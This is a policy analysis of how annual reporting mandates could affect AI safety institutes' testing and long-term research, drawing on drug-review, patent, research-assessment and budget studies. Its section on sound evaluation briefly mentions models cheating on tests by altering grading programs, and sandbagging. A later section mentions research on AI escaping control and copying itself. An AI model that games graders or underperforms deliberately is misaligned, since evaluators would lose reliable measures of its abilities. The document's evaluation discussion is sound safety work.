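Suppose an institute with 40 staff needs one full-time person for reporting, and a department with 4,000 staff needs ten. Everyone else spends an average of one day supplying information and checking drafts. Each person works 220 days a year. These numbers are invented to show the effect of size and are not estimates for either institute.

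| | Small institute | Large department |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 | 4,000 |
| Total working days a year | 8,800 | 880,000 |
| Days spent preparing the report | 220 | 2,200 |
| Days spent by other staff | 40 | 4,000 |
| Total days spent on reporting | 260 | 6,200 |
| Share of all working days | 3.0% | 0.7% |

The small institute would spend about four times as large a share of its time on reporting. If it had to satisfy three mandates, each with its own format and deadline, the work could take 780 days, or almost 9% of its time. If all three accepted the same document, the share could stay close to 3%.

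These percentages could understate the loss, because only a few people may understand the tests well enough to describe them. A biosecurity specialist who has to explain results to budget officials has less time for testing. But a department can absorb much of the work. Commerce and DSIT already report on behalf of their institutes, so the present burden on the institutes is probably small. H.R. 9363 would also place the legal duty on the Commerce Secretary, though the center's staff would presumably have to supply much of the material.

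Measures that are easy to collect are not necessarily better. Maintaining NIST's count of published reports would take almost no staff time. To find out whether hospitals, banks or developers had done anything differently after reading those reports, staff would have to contact them months later, check their answers and try to rule out other explanations. For a center with a few dozen people, that could take more time than all the rest of the reporting.

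## Deadlines, quotas and the quality of expert testing

Test reports are easy to count, but a quota for them could make the tests worse if staff rush to meet it. Drug reviewers and patent examiners are probably the closest comparison. Like the staff of an AI institute, they are specialists who judge complicated products, and outsiders can see how fast they work more easily than how well. American drug reviewers have had deadlines since the 1990s and patent examiners have had quotas for longer, so researchers can compare their decisions under more and less pressure.

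### Drug reviews and the approval clock

In the 1970s and 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return it accepted time limits. It had six months to review "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months, later reduced to 10, to review the rest. It had to meet these limits for nine drugs out of ten. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) explains that the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed this target, but had much less reason to hurry a drug that was already late.

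In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Fourteen percent of the drugs approved near a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or gained a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind of warning on a drug's label, compared with 3% of the others.

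The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the agency's own records had also missed many. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, his corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 5% of 226 others.

Those percentages come to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so small changes to the data matter. If four of the 13 turned out to have had no serious problem, and four more problems were found among the other drugs, the rates would be 10% and 7%.

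In a later, longer study, Carpenter and different co-authors found that, under the six-month limit, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced. In a sample of 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. This analysis allowed for the disease, the year, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience.

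The harm may have come from the final stage of a review, when staff consult outside advisers and settle the wording of the label. FDA reviewers told government inspectors in 2003 that they sometimes rushed to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs with deadlines were less likely than others to go before an advisory committee. But when they compared drugs approved just before a deadline with all the others, the difference in committee reviews was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

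FDA researchers have continued to dispute the link with safety. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argued that Carpenter and colleagues had left out obvious alternative explanations and used data with clear errors. It corrected for both and found no significant relationship between time limits and later safety problems. A second FDA study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (2017), by Schick, Miller and colleagues, used an internal database of 219 drugs and also found no relationship between safety problems and the timing of the review. But only 30 of those drugs gained a warning and 11 left the market, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

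Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, found that safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline. They counted 123 public safety alerts, warnings and withdrawals among 222 products. Their estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.05.

Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer problems than others, so a quick review is not necessarily careless. Straightforward drugs may get through quickly, while difficult drugs may take longer and also be more dangerous, even if reviewers give them all the attention they need. This could also explain the extra problems near deadlines. The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs, but whether they made its decisions worse is unsettled.

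### December approvals

Rushes also occur where no formal deadline explains them. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that American, European and Asian regulators approved 18.6% of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs.

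Cohen and colleagues think regulators were rushing to finish pending reviews before the end of the year. They found no sign that companies had timed their applications to get a December decision, or that drugs approved in December were more novel than others. They estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the US and Europe. The estimate counts every excess death report as a death caused by the drug, although such reports don't prove causation.

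The December surge in FDA drug approvals is hard to blame on reporting mandates. The FDA reports its approvals by financial year, which ends in September, so a rush to improve the annual figures should have come three months earlier. Formal deadlines may even have reduced the surge. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, the FDA said that almost 40% of its approvals came in December between the 1980s and 1992, but that the share for entirely new drugs had since fallen to about 12%. Staff at an AI institute might likewise hurry to finish reports before a holiday, even if nobody counted the reports.

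### Patent examiners' hours and credits

The US Patent and Trademark Office sets the hours allowed for each application based on the technology and the examiner's grade. Examiners earn credits for particular steps, mainly the first written decision on an application and the final disposal of the case. The hours allowed determine how many credits they need every two weeks. For an application on artificial intelligence, a junior examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and a senior one at GS-14 gets 23.4. In a two-week period with 80 hours of examining, the junior examiner would have to deal with about 1.8 applications and the senior one with about 3.4.

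Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these rules to study what happens when experts have less time. Each promotion cuts the time an examiner gets per application by roughly 10% to 15%, so they could compare the same person before and after. They had records of almost 1.2 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random among examiners in the same field, so promoted examiners probably didn't get better inventions to judge.

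Patent examiners who had less time per application approved a larger share of them. Between pay grades GS-7 and GS-14, examiners' time per application fell by about half and the share they granted rose by 18.6 percentage points, or by 10.3 points after adjusting for years of experience. The average grant rate across all examiners was 68%. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application as obvious, a judgement that takes particularly long to justify.

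To check whether senior examiners were right to grant more patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Inventions that examiners approved after a promotion that cut their time per application were less likely to receive patents there, which suggests that some of the extra patents were weak.

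Senior examiners also need less approval from colleagues, which could also have raised their grant rates. But between GS-7 and GS-12, where a more senior examiner still had to review every decision, the rate rose by 4.9 points after allowing for experience. Time is therefore a plausible cause, although promotion could have changed examiners' behaviour in some other way.

The errors went in one direction because the law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who finds no reason to reject it has to grant it. Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar default, since testers who stop early will usually report that they found nothing. Too little testing time would therefore make AI models look safer than they are.

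A rush at the end of the two-week quota period had a different effect. *Procrastination in the Workplace* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016) examined nearly two million applications and found that examiners completed about half of their first decisions on the last day of the period. These decisions were much less likely to be approvals. An examiner short of time could send a hasty rejection, which was not final, and study the application properly once the applicant had replied.

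By the end of the process, these applications had received nearly as much scrutiny as others. The main harm was delay, which may have accounted for up to 17% of the growth in the Patent Office's backlog. Frakes and Wasserman attribute the bunching largely to procrastination, partly because it increased as soon as examiners began working from home.

Time pressure therefore did less damage when examiners could return to the work later. An AI institute that sends a developer rough findings can correct them in the next round of testing. If it publishes a final report after too little testing, it may never revisit the work, especially if corrections do not count toward its performance figures.

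Steadier incentives might prevent the rush. The Patent Office tried this in 2011, when it changed its bonuses to discourage examiners from putting off work until the end of the period. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) points out a possible disadvantage of steadier incentives. A quota lets people decide how to spend their time between deadlines, which may improve quality, and steadier incentives could take away some of that freedom. A tester who finds something strange in a model may need to investigate it for three weeks without producing anything, which an annual target would allow but a weekly one would not.

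### Trainees and money at the end of the year

Job-training centres had less control over their results than patent examiners, but they could choose when to report those results. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a federal programme of the 1980s and 1990s, centres could win extra money if enough of their trainees had jobs. The programme recorded whether a trainee had a job on the day the centre formally removed them from its rolls, which could be up to 90 days after training ended. A centre could immediately remove anyone who had found work and wait to see whether the others did. Near the end of the year, it could also choose which year a disappointing result would count towards.

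Such timing could do harm if it takes staff away from useful work. Courty and Marschke (2004) examined this in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* and found that the timing had a negative effect on the programme's real goal. They studied centres that could win money for good figures, so the effect would probably be weaker at an institute that only had to file a report. But staff who spent September getting a report through editing and clearance would have less time for testing, even if every date and finding in it were correct.

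Budgets that expire can also cause a rush. Agencies that do not know what they will need often hold money back, then have to spend it before the financial year ends. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied American federal contracts from 2004 to 2009 and found that spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

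Liebman and Mahoney tested whether agencies spent this money badly by comparing ratings of information technology projects worth $130 billion. Year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely as other projects to score below the middle of the scale. The ratings came partly from agencies' own officials, and year-end projects may have differed from the others in ways Liebman and Mahoney could not measure. The Justice Department, which could keep unspent money for later technology projects, had only a small year-end surge. But it had only one major contract in the last quarter, too few to show whether keeping the money improved quality.

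Late budgets could create the same pressure at the US center. If the center received a large increase in the spring, managers might buy whatever testing services a contractor could deliver by September. This would be less likely if the money did not expire, and Congress has usually let NIST keep its research funds until it spends them. Even then, a promise of eight reports by the end of September could create a rush, because the deadline would not move.

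### What a sound model evaluation needs

In January 2026 the US center published draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, and an automated one uses software to run the tasks and score the answers. The guidance covers choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Each stage involves difficult work that is mostly invisible in the final score.

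Evaluators first have to state the construct, the ability or tendency they want to measure. "Hacking skill" is too vague because it could mean finding a known type of flaw in a short program, or breaking into a defended company network over several days without anybody noticing. A model might do the first well and the second badly.

Test tasks have to match the ability being measured. Many hacking benchmarks consist of puzzles in which the model must find a hidden string of text. These puzzles are easy to score, but a real network may have no way in, and its security staff may notice the attack. A high score on the puzzles would be a reason to run a more realistic test, but it would not show that the model could attack a bank.

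Evaluators also need to put enough effort into elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. A model may fail a test because it has no way to run code, reaches a limit on the number of steps, or refuses. A determined attacker might get round all of these problems. To elicit a model's abilities, evaluators try different instructions and tools, give it more time and computing power, and sometimes use a version without the usual refusals.

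Testers need many attempts to rule out a low success rate. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 14% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so 20 straight failures cannot confidently rule out a success rate that high. For 100 straight failures, the same calculation gives a success rate of 3%. An attacker who can try thousands of times could exploit either rate.

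A high score may also be misleading. If the tasks or their answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination, the model may remember a solution instead of working one out. A model can also cheat during the test, for instance by finding the answer online or altering the program that grades it. Evaluators cannot detect this from the score alone, so they have to read records of what the model did. The records may also show signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

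Finally, evaluators need to say how uncertain the result is. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the tasks in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar tasks. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, with a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easy tasks and a 30% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. The table gives the 95% margin of error, assuming that the tasks are a random sample from the wider set.

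| Attempts at each task | Margin for these 100 tasks | Margin for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.6 points | ±9.6 points |
| 10 | ±2.4 points | ±6.4 points |

Ten attempts at each task measure the model's performance on these 100 tasks precisely but leave considerable doubt about its performance on similar ones. To reduce that doubt much further, evaluators would have to write new tasks. Most readers want to know what the model would do outside the test, so a report that gave only the smaller margin of error, the one for these 100 tasks, would make the result look more precise than it was for their purposes. Neither margin covers errors from contamination, weak elicitation or a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

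### What a rushed team could leave out

Most of these steps take longer than running the test. The invented figures below show how a team could produce more reports with the same staff.

| Step | Thorough test (staff days) | Rushed test (staff days) | Risk of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the construct and choose or write tasks | 12 | 2 | An old benchmark misses a new danger |
| Draw out the model's abilities | 24 | 6 | The model looks safer than it is |
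| Look for cheating and contamination | 10 | 1 | The model looks more capable than it is |
| Run the final test and analyse uncertainty | 6 | 3 | A chance difference looks like progress |
| Write the report | 8 | 8 | None |
| Total | 60 | 20 | |

With 240 staff days, the team could publish four thorough reports or 12 rushed ones. Under NIST's proposed measure, the rushed reports would earn three times as much credit. Every number in them could be accurate, and a reader who saw only the scores might not notice any difference.

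A quicker test may still be just as good. Once a team has written reliable tasks and software, it can reuse them, so its second report on similar models should take less time than the first. AI models can also help the team read long test records. Other researchers may notice poor work, particularly on open-weight models, which they can test themselves. They would find it much harder to check a report on a closed model that the developer had given only to the institute.

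A target for reports would also favour automated benchmarks over studies with human participants. To find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous, researchers can give one group the model and another only ordinary internet access, then compare how well each does on a safe version of the task. This tests that much more directly than asking the model biology questions, because people may misunderstand good advice or follow bad advice.

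Such studies are slow and need a lot of people. Suppose 10% of participants would succeed without the model and 20% with it. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would have to get ethical approval, recruit 400 people, supervise them and score their work. By the time they finished, the developer might have replaced the model. The study would probably count as one report, the same as a benchmark that took an afternoon to run.

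A hurried team could run the study with 20 people in each group, but it would probably find no significant difference even if the model doubled the success rate. Careless readers might take this as evidence of safety. Dropping the study might do less harm if the team said openly that the question remained unanswered.

Benchmarks are still useful because they can cover many models quickly and show which ones deserve closer study, whereas human studies are too expensive to repeat for every release. A reporting mandate would distort testing if it led an institute to choose a benchmark to raise its number of evaluations when the question required a study with human participants.

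### Release dates and reporting dates

AI institutes cannot avoid deadlines altogether, because developers decide when to release their models. Suppose a model has ten serious flaws and will come out in two weeks. A quick test might find six of them in that time, while a thorough one might find nine but take six weeks. The quick test would do more good at first, because the developer could fix six flaws before anybody used the model. The team could then keep testing for the three others that the thorough test might have found.

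A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so a late review keeps useful drugs from patients but also protects them from dangerous ones. A late AI test does not protect people from a dangerous model that is already in use. The case for working quickly, even if quality suffers somewhat, is therefore stronger for an AI test before release than for a drug review.

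The FDA's review deadline resembles a release deadline in one respect, because each drug has its own date, which depends on when the company submits it. A reporting deadline falls on the same date every year, whatever developers are doing (30 September for the US center and 31 March for UK AISI). The evidence on drug deadlines is therefore more relevant to testing before a release than to annual reporting, for which the job-training centres are the better comparison.

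The two kinds of deadline could conflict. Imagine that in mid-September the US center has published seven reports against a target of eight. Staff are halfway through the eighth, on a model that has been in use since June, when a developer offers access to a much more capable model that it will release on 10 October. Finishing the report would meet the target. Switching to the new model could prevent more harm, but it would leave the center one report short for the fiscal year.

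A fixed reporting date can also help if staff would otherwise keep polishing a report. If people start using a model in June, an adequate report in September could be more useful to them than an excellent one in December. But the end of the financial year is a poor guide to when to stop testing and publish. A better guide would be how quickly the remaining tests are revealing new problems and how soon somebody has to decide whether to use the model.

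## Long-term research under annual reporting

Unlike a rushed test, a long research project may not produce a report by the end of the financial year. It may also fail in the end, even if trying it was the right decision. Economists who have studied how to sponsor work that will probably fail at first recommend patience with early failure and generous rewards for later success.

### When a new method is worth trying

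In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) imagines a worker who has two years and a choice of two methods. The familiar method has a known chance of success. The new one is less likely to succeed in the first year, but if it succeeds, the worker learns that it is better than the familiar one. If it fails, the worker can go back to the familiar method.

Suppose a team that looks for hidden abilities in AI models has a 50% chance of success each year with its familiar method. A new method has a 40% chance in the first year. If it works, its chance in the second year rises to 80%. The expected number of successes over the two years is:

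Familiar method: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00

New method first: 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

Trying the new method is worse in the first year but slightly better over two years. Whether the team tries it may depend on how officials reward success. The table shows the team's expected reward if each rewarded success is worth 1.

| What officials reward | Familiar method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
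| Success in either year, with secure funding | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Success in either year, but funding ends after a first-year failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Success in the first year only | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success in the second year only, with secure funding | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Rewarding each year's success does not discourage the team from using the new method as long as its funding is secure. But if a bad first year would end the funding, the familiar method becomes the better choice. Rewarding only the second year gives the team the strongest reason to experiment. The stronger incentive matters because new methods often take more work, and a difference of 0.02 would not justify much extra effort.

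In Manso's model, officials cannot see which method people chose or whether they worked at all. The cheapest way to get people to try the new method is to pay nothing for an early success, but to reward two successes in a row and also a success that follows a failure. This means somebody who fails and then succeeds earns more than somebody who succeeds and then fails.

Officials should sometimes even pay for early failure, depending on whether failure or success is better evidence that people took the risk. In the example, the new method makes a first-year failure 1.2 times as likely (60% instead of 50%) and two successes 1.28 times as likely (32% instead of 25%), so officials should reward the two successes. If early failure were the stronger evidence, officials could pay for it, but they would also need a large reward for later success, or people could earn the money by doing nothing.

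Manso also finds that a series of one-year contracts works perfectly well for familiar methods. For new methods, such a series always costs more than a long-term commitment, and sometimes no such series works. An institute whose budget Congress reconsiders every year is in a similar position, because nobody can promise its researchers that a bad year will be forgiven.

But regular reviews can help research. In Manso's model, people need to know how the first year went to decide which method to use in the second. If the team in the example never learned its first-year result, its best choice would be to use the familiar method in both years. Annual reporting is therefore compatible with long-term research if officials use the reports to adjust projects and do not end funding after one failure.

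Florian Ederer and Manso tested part of the theory in a laboratory experiment, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and could either fine-tune a strategy they had been given or look for a better one. Some received a share of the profits from every round, some received a share from only the last ten rounds, and others received a fixed wage. By the end, about 80% of those paid only for the later rounds were selling at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for every round. However, a short game is weak evidence about professional scientists, who have reputations to protect and care about their subject.

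### Long and short grants for biologists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares biologists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, with biologists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. HHMI appointed investigators for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and gave those it dropped time and money to wind down their work. Investigators could change direction whenever they liked. NIH typically funded a specified project for three to five years and was less forgiving at renewal.

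Because HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the probability that HHMI would appoint them, and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the investigators. They then compared how much each group's work changed after the appointments, which cancels out any constant difference between the groups.

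HHMI support increased the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that attracted fewer citations, adjusted for the papers' age, than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. They moved into new topics more often, too. Manso's theory predicts all of these changes when people take more risks.

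However, the flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem, because their number rose about as fast as the total number of papers. The proportion of papers that became major successes, by contrast, rose by about 40%.

The main worry is that HHMI may have picked people who were already about to do their best work. Its reviewers could consider a scientist's plans and ideas, which do not appear in a publication record, so the weighting could not fully adjust for them. HHMI also provided generous funding and considerable prestige. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the whole package helped, but it cannot show how much was due to the longer horizon. Even the NIH grants lasted for years, so the study offers little direct evidence about a yearly cycle.

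### Britain's research assessments

Since 1986, panels of experts have rated the research of British university departments every three to seven years. The exercise has been called the Research Excellence Framework (REF) since the round that ended in 2014. The results now help determine how universities share around £2 billion a year. According to Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues (2018), who reviewed the evidence for the government, universities can spend this kind of funding as they see fit, unlike project grants.

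The REF seems to have increased the quantity and quality of research in at least two subjects, economics and business. *Performance-based research funding* (Banal-Estanol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues, 2023) compared research in these subjects at British universities with research at American ones, which face no such exercise. It matched each British university with a weighted combination of American universities with a similar record from 2001 to 2008. Between 2009 and 2014, when the new REF offered much larger rewards for the highest-rated work, the British universities published more papers than their American counterparts, and more in leading journals.

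The number of papers per author did not rise, because British universities also had more authors. If they recruited people who would have done the same research elsewhere, some of the additional papers would have been written anyway. The increase in papers in leading journals was limited to the Russell Group of large research universities. Other events may have contributed, since the effects were strongest from 2012, when universities in England began charging much higher tuition fees. The study measures the effect of strengthening an existing assessment, which could differ from the effect of introducing one.

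Banal-Estanol and colleagues found no overall shift from economics to business topics of the kind some economists had feared. But at universities that moved their submissions from the economics panel to the business panel, the proportion of economics papers in leading journals fell, and the proportion of business papers did not rise to compensate.

Evidence on timing is less favourable to the REF. *Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues, 2023) examined almost 3.6 million publications by British researchers. Papers published just before an assessment deadline received fewer citations and appeared in less influential journals, and both patterns reversed abruptly after the deadline. *The REF is ruining UK research* (Groen-Xu and Coveney, 2023) reports that researchers published 4% more papers before a deadline and that these papers received 5% fewer citations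 over the next five years. The journals that published the pre-deadline papers also had a 9% shorter citation "half-life", which suggests that the papers covered topics that dated sooner.

These effects are modest, and they could reflect a natural cycle in which researchers finish easy projects together and then start on harder ones. But Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows* reports that the same researchers published more steadily in years they spent abroad, which makes the deadline a more likely cause.

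Steven Hill, then head of research policy at England's university funding council, objected to an earlier version of the research, which relied mainly on papers that universities had submitted for assessment. He pointed out in Times Higher Education that universities chose their 2007 papers almost immediately, before anybody could cite them, but chose their 2008 papers in 2013, when they could see which had been successful. Papers from just after the deadline would therefore look better even if researchers had not rushed to meet it.

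Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues replied in *Looming REF deadlines lead to a rush in publication* that universities already knew each journal's influence when they chose which papers to submit, yet the papers from just before the deadline had appeared in less influential ones. These submitted papers had received 12% fewer citations, while Groen-Xu and Coveney later reported a 5% gap for publications generally. Hill's explanation may account for much of the difference between the two figures, but not for the 5% gap among all publications.

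The rush was more pronounced in departments that depended less on REF money, perhaps because prestige mattered more than funding or because those departments differed in other ways. Groen-Xu and colleagues also thought that science could be less productive with no assessment than with an assessment that has these side effects.

Assessment may have affected which topics researchers study in ways that citations cannot show. Marques, Powell and colleagues (2017), writing about educational research, cite studies that found assessment had made research in some fields more uniform and more short-term. This would be a serious problem in AI safety, where nobody knows which approach will work, so it is useful for different teams to try different ones.

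The next round may put less pressure on individuals. REF 2029 (2026) published its final guidance in November, with submissions due two years later. In an earlier announcement, REF 2029 said that research outputs and other contributions to knowledge will count for 55% of the result and the research environment for 20%. Times Higher Education's *REF 2029 downgrades research culture, restores five output limit* reports that universities will have to submit an average of 2.5 outputs per full-time researcher, with a maximum of five and no minimum for any one person. A researcher could then spend the whole period on one difficult problem and publish nothing, as long as colleagues produced enough.

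### Research agencies under GPRA

American research agencies faced a much shorter cycle. When GPRA required yearly goals in the late 1990s, many scientists objected that nobody could schedule a discovery. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, agreed in part. It concluded in 1999 that agencies could report annually on the quality and relevance of basic research but could not predict its practical benefits, and that judging such research by its short-term relevance would be destructive.

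The agencies responded in different ways. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly funds university research, got OMB's permission to state some goals in words rather than numbers. One goal was that its grants produce discoveries at the frontier of science, and outside experts judged whether they had. NSF kept numerical targets for administrative work, such as telling 70% of applicants within six months whether they would receive a grant. The Energy Department's science office tracked how many hours its large research facilities ran out of those scheduled.

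NIH sorted its goals for research results by risk and by how long they should take, up to ten years. One of the riskiest was to develop an HIV vaccine by 2010. NIH missed that goal, but in the years before the deadline it could report whether it had completed each year's planned steps, such as starting a trial. Officials could check these milestones, but could not tell from them whether the steps were leading towards a vaccine.

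PART caused more trouble, because OMB also wanted programmes to show that they were becoming more efficient. The Environmental Protection Agency struggled to do this for research and asked the National Academies for help. The Academies' committee concluded in 2008 that measuring a research programme's efficiency by its ultimate outcomes was neither achievable nor valid in most cases. Agencies could measure how efficiently they processed grants or ran laboratories, but they could not know the cost of each future health benefit at the time of the report.

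Research agencies nevertheless often did well under PART, and OMB gave NSF's programmes its highest rating. There seems to be no good evidence that GPRA or PART changed which problems American scientists studied. The agencies mostly found goals that suited research, or measured something else. A small institute might find this harder, because NSF had thousands of grants to draw examples from and influential supporters in universities. If the US center had three long projects and all of them failed in the same year, describing the year in words would not make it look much better.

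### Long-horizon work at the two institutes

Some of UK AISI's research could take longer than a year to produce a usable result. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes work on whether AI systems could escape human control. Researchers use methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to work out how safeguards might fail, then try to predict which future AI abilities would make today's safeguards obsolete. They break those abilities down into smaller ones that they can test. For example, they built a set of 50 tasks to address the danger that a model could copy itself across the internet.

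Such a project produces a countable result only at the end, and even then the result may be that current models cannot do most of the tasks. Alignment research is usually harder to schedule. A team testing whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones may not know whether the question has an answer, let alone whether it will find one before the annual report is due.

The institute also studies the science of evaluation, or how to make tests more accurate and more useful for decisions. This research directly supports the tests that officials can count. For example, according to the agenda, quick automated tests of hacking ability often fail to show the most a model can do. UK AISI therefore developed a method in which cyber and AI specialists work together to find the limits of what a model can do.

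UK AISI pays outside researchers to work on alignment through its Alignment Project, which had £27 million by February 2026, some of it from companies and other partners. These grants may withstand pressure from a reporting mandate better than research by the institute's own staff. Once UK AISI has awarded a two-year grant, managers cannot easily move a university team to testing in the last month of the financial year. Such a grant resembles the long-term commitment that Manso recommends. But the institute can cut money it has not yet awarded more easily than its own researchers' jobs, so the next round of grants could be more exposed.

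The US center does similar work on a smaller scale, including guidance and statistical research on benchmarks. Most of NIST's other research is unrelated to AI, though some of it is a useful example of long-term work competing for funding.

### NIST's cuts to basic research

NIST's 2027 request would expand AI testing but cut fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement, by $52.9 million and exploratory measurement research by $5.8 million. The table compares these cuts with some of NIST's other proposals, in millions of dollars. The second column shows what each programme would cost in 2027 if it continued unchanged.

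| Programme | Unchanged | Requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 56.9 | 73.0 | +28% |
| Measurement services | 80.2 | 80.2 | 0% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 89.5 | 85.0 | −5% |
| Fundamental and applied metrology | 257.4 | 204.5 | −21% |
| Exploratory measurement research | 25.8 | 20.0 | −23% |
| Quantum science and technology | 91.5 | 62.0 | −32% |
| Biotechnology | 58.4 | 38.0 | −35% |
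| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.4 | 0 | −100% |

At first sight, this looks like crowding out. NIST would spend more on AI, for which it offers Congress a count of reports, and less on research with uncertain results. It would also protect measurement services such as instrument calibrations and sales of reference materials, both of which it has counted in its reports to Congress for many years.

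But budget politics can explain these choices. The Trump administration wanted a much smaller NIST and regarded AI as a priority, so it would probably have proposed similar changes even without performance reporting. The $16.1 million increase for AI is also far too small to account for the cuts, which would take more than three times as much from metrology alone.

The other programmes do not fit the crowding-out explanation well. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers, surveys its clients and reports the jobs and sales they attribute to its help. Few parts of NIST can report more figures, yet it would lose all its federal funding. Biotechnology would lose a larger share than exploratory research. The request therefore shows that long-term work at NIST is vulnerable, but it is not evidence that performance reporting is the cause.

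### Does AI move too fast for long projects?

Even someone who accepts the points above about biologists could doubt that an AI institute should do five-year research. A method for testing today's models may be useless on the models of 2031. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a warning that arrives in two years may be too late. On this view, annual reporting would help by stopping researchers from spending public money on problems that will change before they finish.

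Manso's model lends this some support. In his example, a new method has a 30% chance of success at first and 70% after a success, compared with 50% for the familiar one. If people try the new method for a year and then stick with whichever looks better, they average 0.86 successes over two years, compared with 1.00 from the familiar method. Their total becomes higher only if they can go on using what they learned until at least the fifth year. If AI changed so quickly that every method became useless after three years, they would do better with the familiar one.

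Fast progress can also make familiar methods useless. In the earlier example, the team's familiar method succeeds half the time. If newer AI models reduced its chance of success to 30% in the second year, trying the new method first would produce an average of 0.90 successes, compared with 0.80 from sticking to the familiar one. The advantage of experimenting would be five times as large as before, provided the new method still worked on the newer models.

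So how long a problem lasts matters more than how fast the field moves. Models may be able to solve every task in a hacking test after a year. But telling whether a model is hiding an ability, and judging real danger from artificial tasks, have remained problems through several generations of models. Research on them could still be useful in five years, although nobody can guarantee it.

It also matters whether anybody else would do the work. Universities can study many alignment questions as well as a government can, and a long project there would not take staff away from urgent tests. But they usually lack access to closed models and secret information about threats. UK AISI therefore has more reason to assign staff to long projects that need this access than to those any good laboratory could do. Its agenda already gives priority to solutions that a government-backed body is best placed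 to provide.

Research in a fast-moving field may also need less than five years. Moqi Groen-Xu, the lead researcher on the British deadline studies, told Queen Mary University of London that an assessment every five years may hardly affect which projects computer scientists choose, because their projects are short. An annual cycle could affect them a great deal, because a two-year AI project would face two annual reports, whereas many two-year projects fit between one REF deadline and the next. The field's speed is therefore a good reason for an institute to avoid most five-year projects, but a poor reason to expect results from every project within 12 months.

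### How to recognise crowding out

To find out whether a reporting mandate crowds out long-horizon work, an evaluator would need records of how staff divided their time between short and long projects for several years before and after the mandate. Managers would have to record each project's expected length when it started. Otherwise, a three-year project cancelled after six months would look like a short one. The evaluator would also need to know how much money and computing power each project used, since researchers can spend as much time on long projects as before and still lose the means to run experiments.

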